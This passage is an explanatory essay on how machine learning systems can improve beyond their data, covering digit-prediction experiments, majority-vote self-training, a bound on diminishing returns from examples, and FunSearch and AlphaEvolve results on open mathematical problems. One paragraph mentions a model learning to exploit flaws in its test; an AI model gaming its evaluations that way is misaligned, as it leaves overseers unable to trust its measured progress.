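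In another of Zenil's experiments, several methods were given the same 16 digits and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those digits got 54 per cent right. Another method took a list of rules, averaged the predictions of those that fitted the digits, and got 75 per cent right. The comparison is unequal because the list always included the right rule and the network had no list. But the accuracy of the list method rose as the program could use longer rules, even though the evidence stayed the same.

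Wang and colleagues trained a language model on its own most common answers, and it improved without an answer key, which makes it a harder case for the claim. However, majority voting does more than imitate. Like the chess network that always played the most popular move, it can filter out scattered errors, so it works as a rough test of the answers. It can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

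Zenil also warns that a model may be a poor judge of other models in its family. In digit-prediction tests of 26 language models, those from the same family tended to depart from a set of simple rules in similar ways. The correlation was 0.47 within families and 0.29 between them. The comparison was exploratory, and part of the similarity may come from the method of analysis.

Even an independent test can become useless if the model learns to exploit its flaws. In chess the test never has to change, but a machine meant to improve at everything would sometimes have to change its tests without simply making them easier to pass. Zenil regards this as the unsolved part of the problem, not as proof that improvement is impossible.

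### Diminishing returns from more examples

Outside data may also become less useful as they accumulate. Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, a preprint, proves a bound on what one more example can add. If a system already has n examples, the next one provides at most

½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits

of new information. The second example can add half a bit, but the 1,001st can add only about 0.0007. Summed over many examples, the bound allows half a bit each time the training set doubles.

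Learning works this way when every example is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. Halving the error in an average gains you one bit and takes four times as many measurements. But not all learning can work this way, because you learn as much from each new entry in a telephone directory as from the last, however many you have already read.

Language falls in between. Finzi and colleagues use published measurements of how language models improve with more text to derive a formula for how much structure a model with unlimited computing power could extract from a given amount of text. The formula implies that ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure. For a trillion tokens, it gives roughly 9×10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes. Stone's bound, applied literally to a trillion examples, would allow only about 20 bits beyond those from the first example.

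Diminishing returns slow progress but don't cap it, because Stone's total grows without limit as examples accumulate, though very slowly. The bound depends only on the number of examples, not on who supplied them, so a student can still overtake its teacher if it has more examples.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A sceptic could say that all these machines only did better at things people already knew how to do. Solving an open problem is a stricter test, because no human teacher has the answer.

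In 2023, DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs, typically a million or more in each search. It tested the programs and kept the ones that scored best as starting points for more. One problem was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The largest set mathematicians had found had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

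Its successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way in 2025 to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best method that also worked as a building block for larger tables had needed 49. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth.

For these results, people chose the problems, provided a starting program and wrote the code that scored each attempt. The language models had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing and programming. But nobody supplied the set of 512 points or the method with 48 multiplications. Like Ashby's gardener with his sieve, the researchers only had to know how to recognise a better answer.

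Such tests are easy to write for some problems and very hard for others. A computer can confirm in moments that no three of 512 points lie on a line, but it can't score a new theory of consciousness. Success at open problems is therefore evidence mainly about fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.
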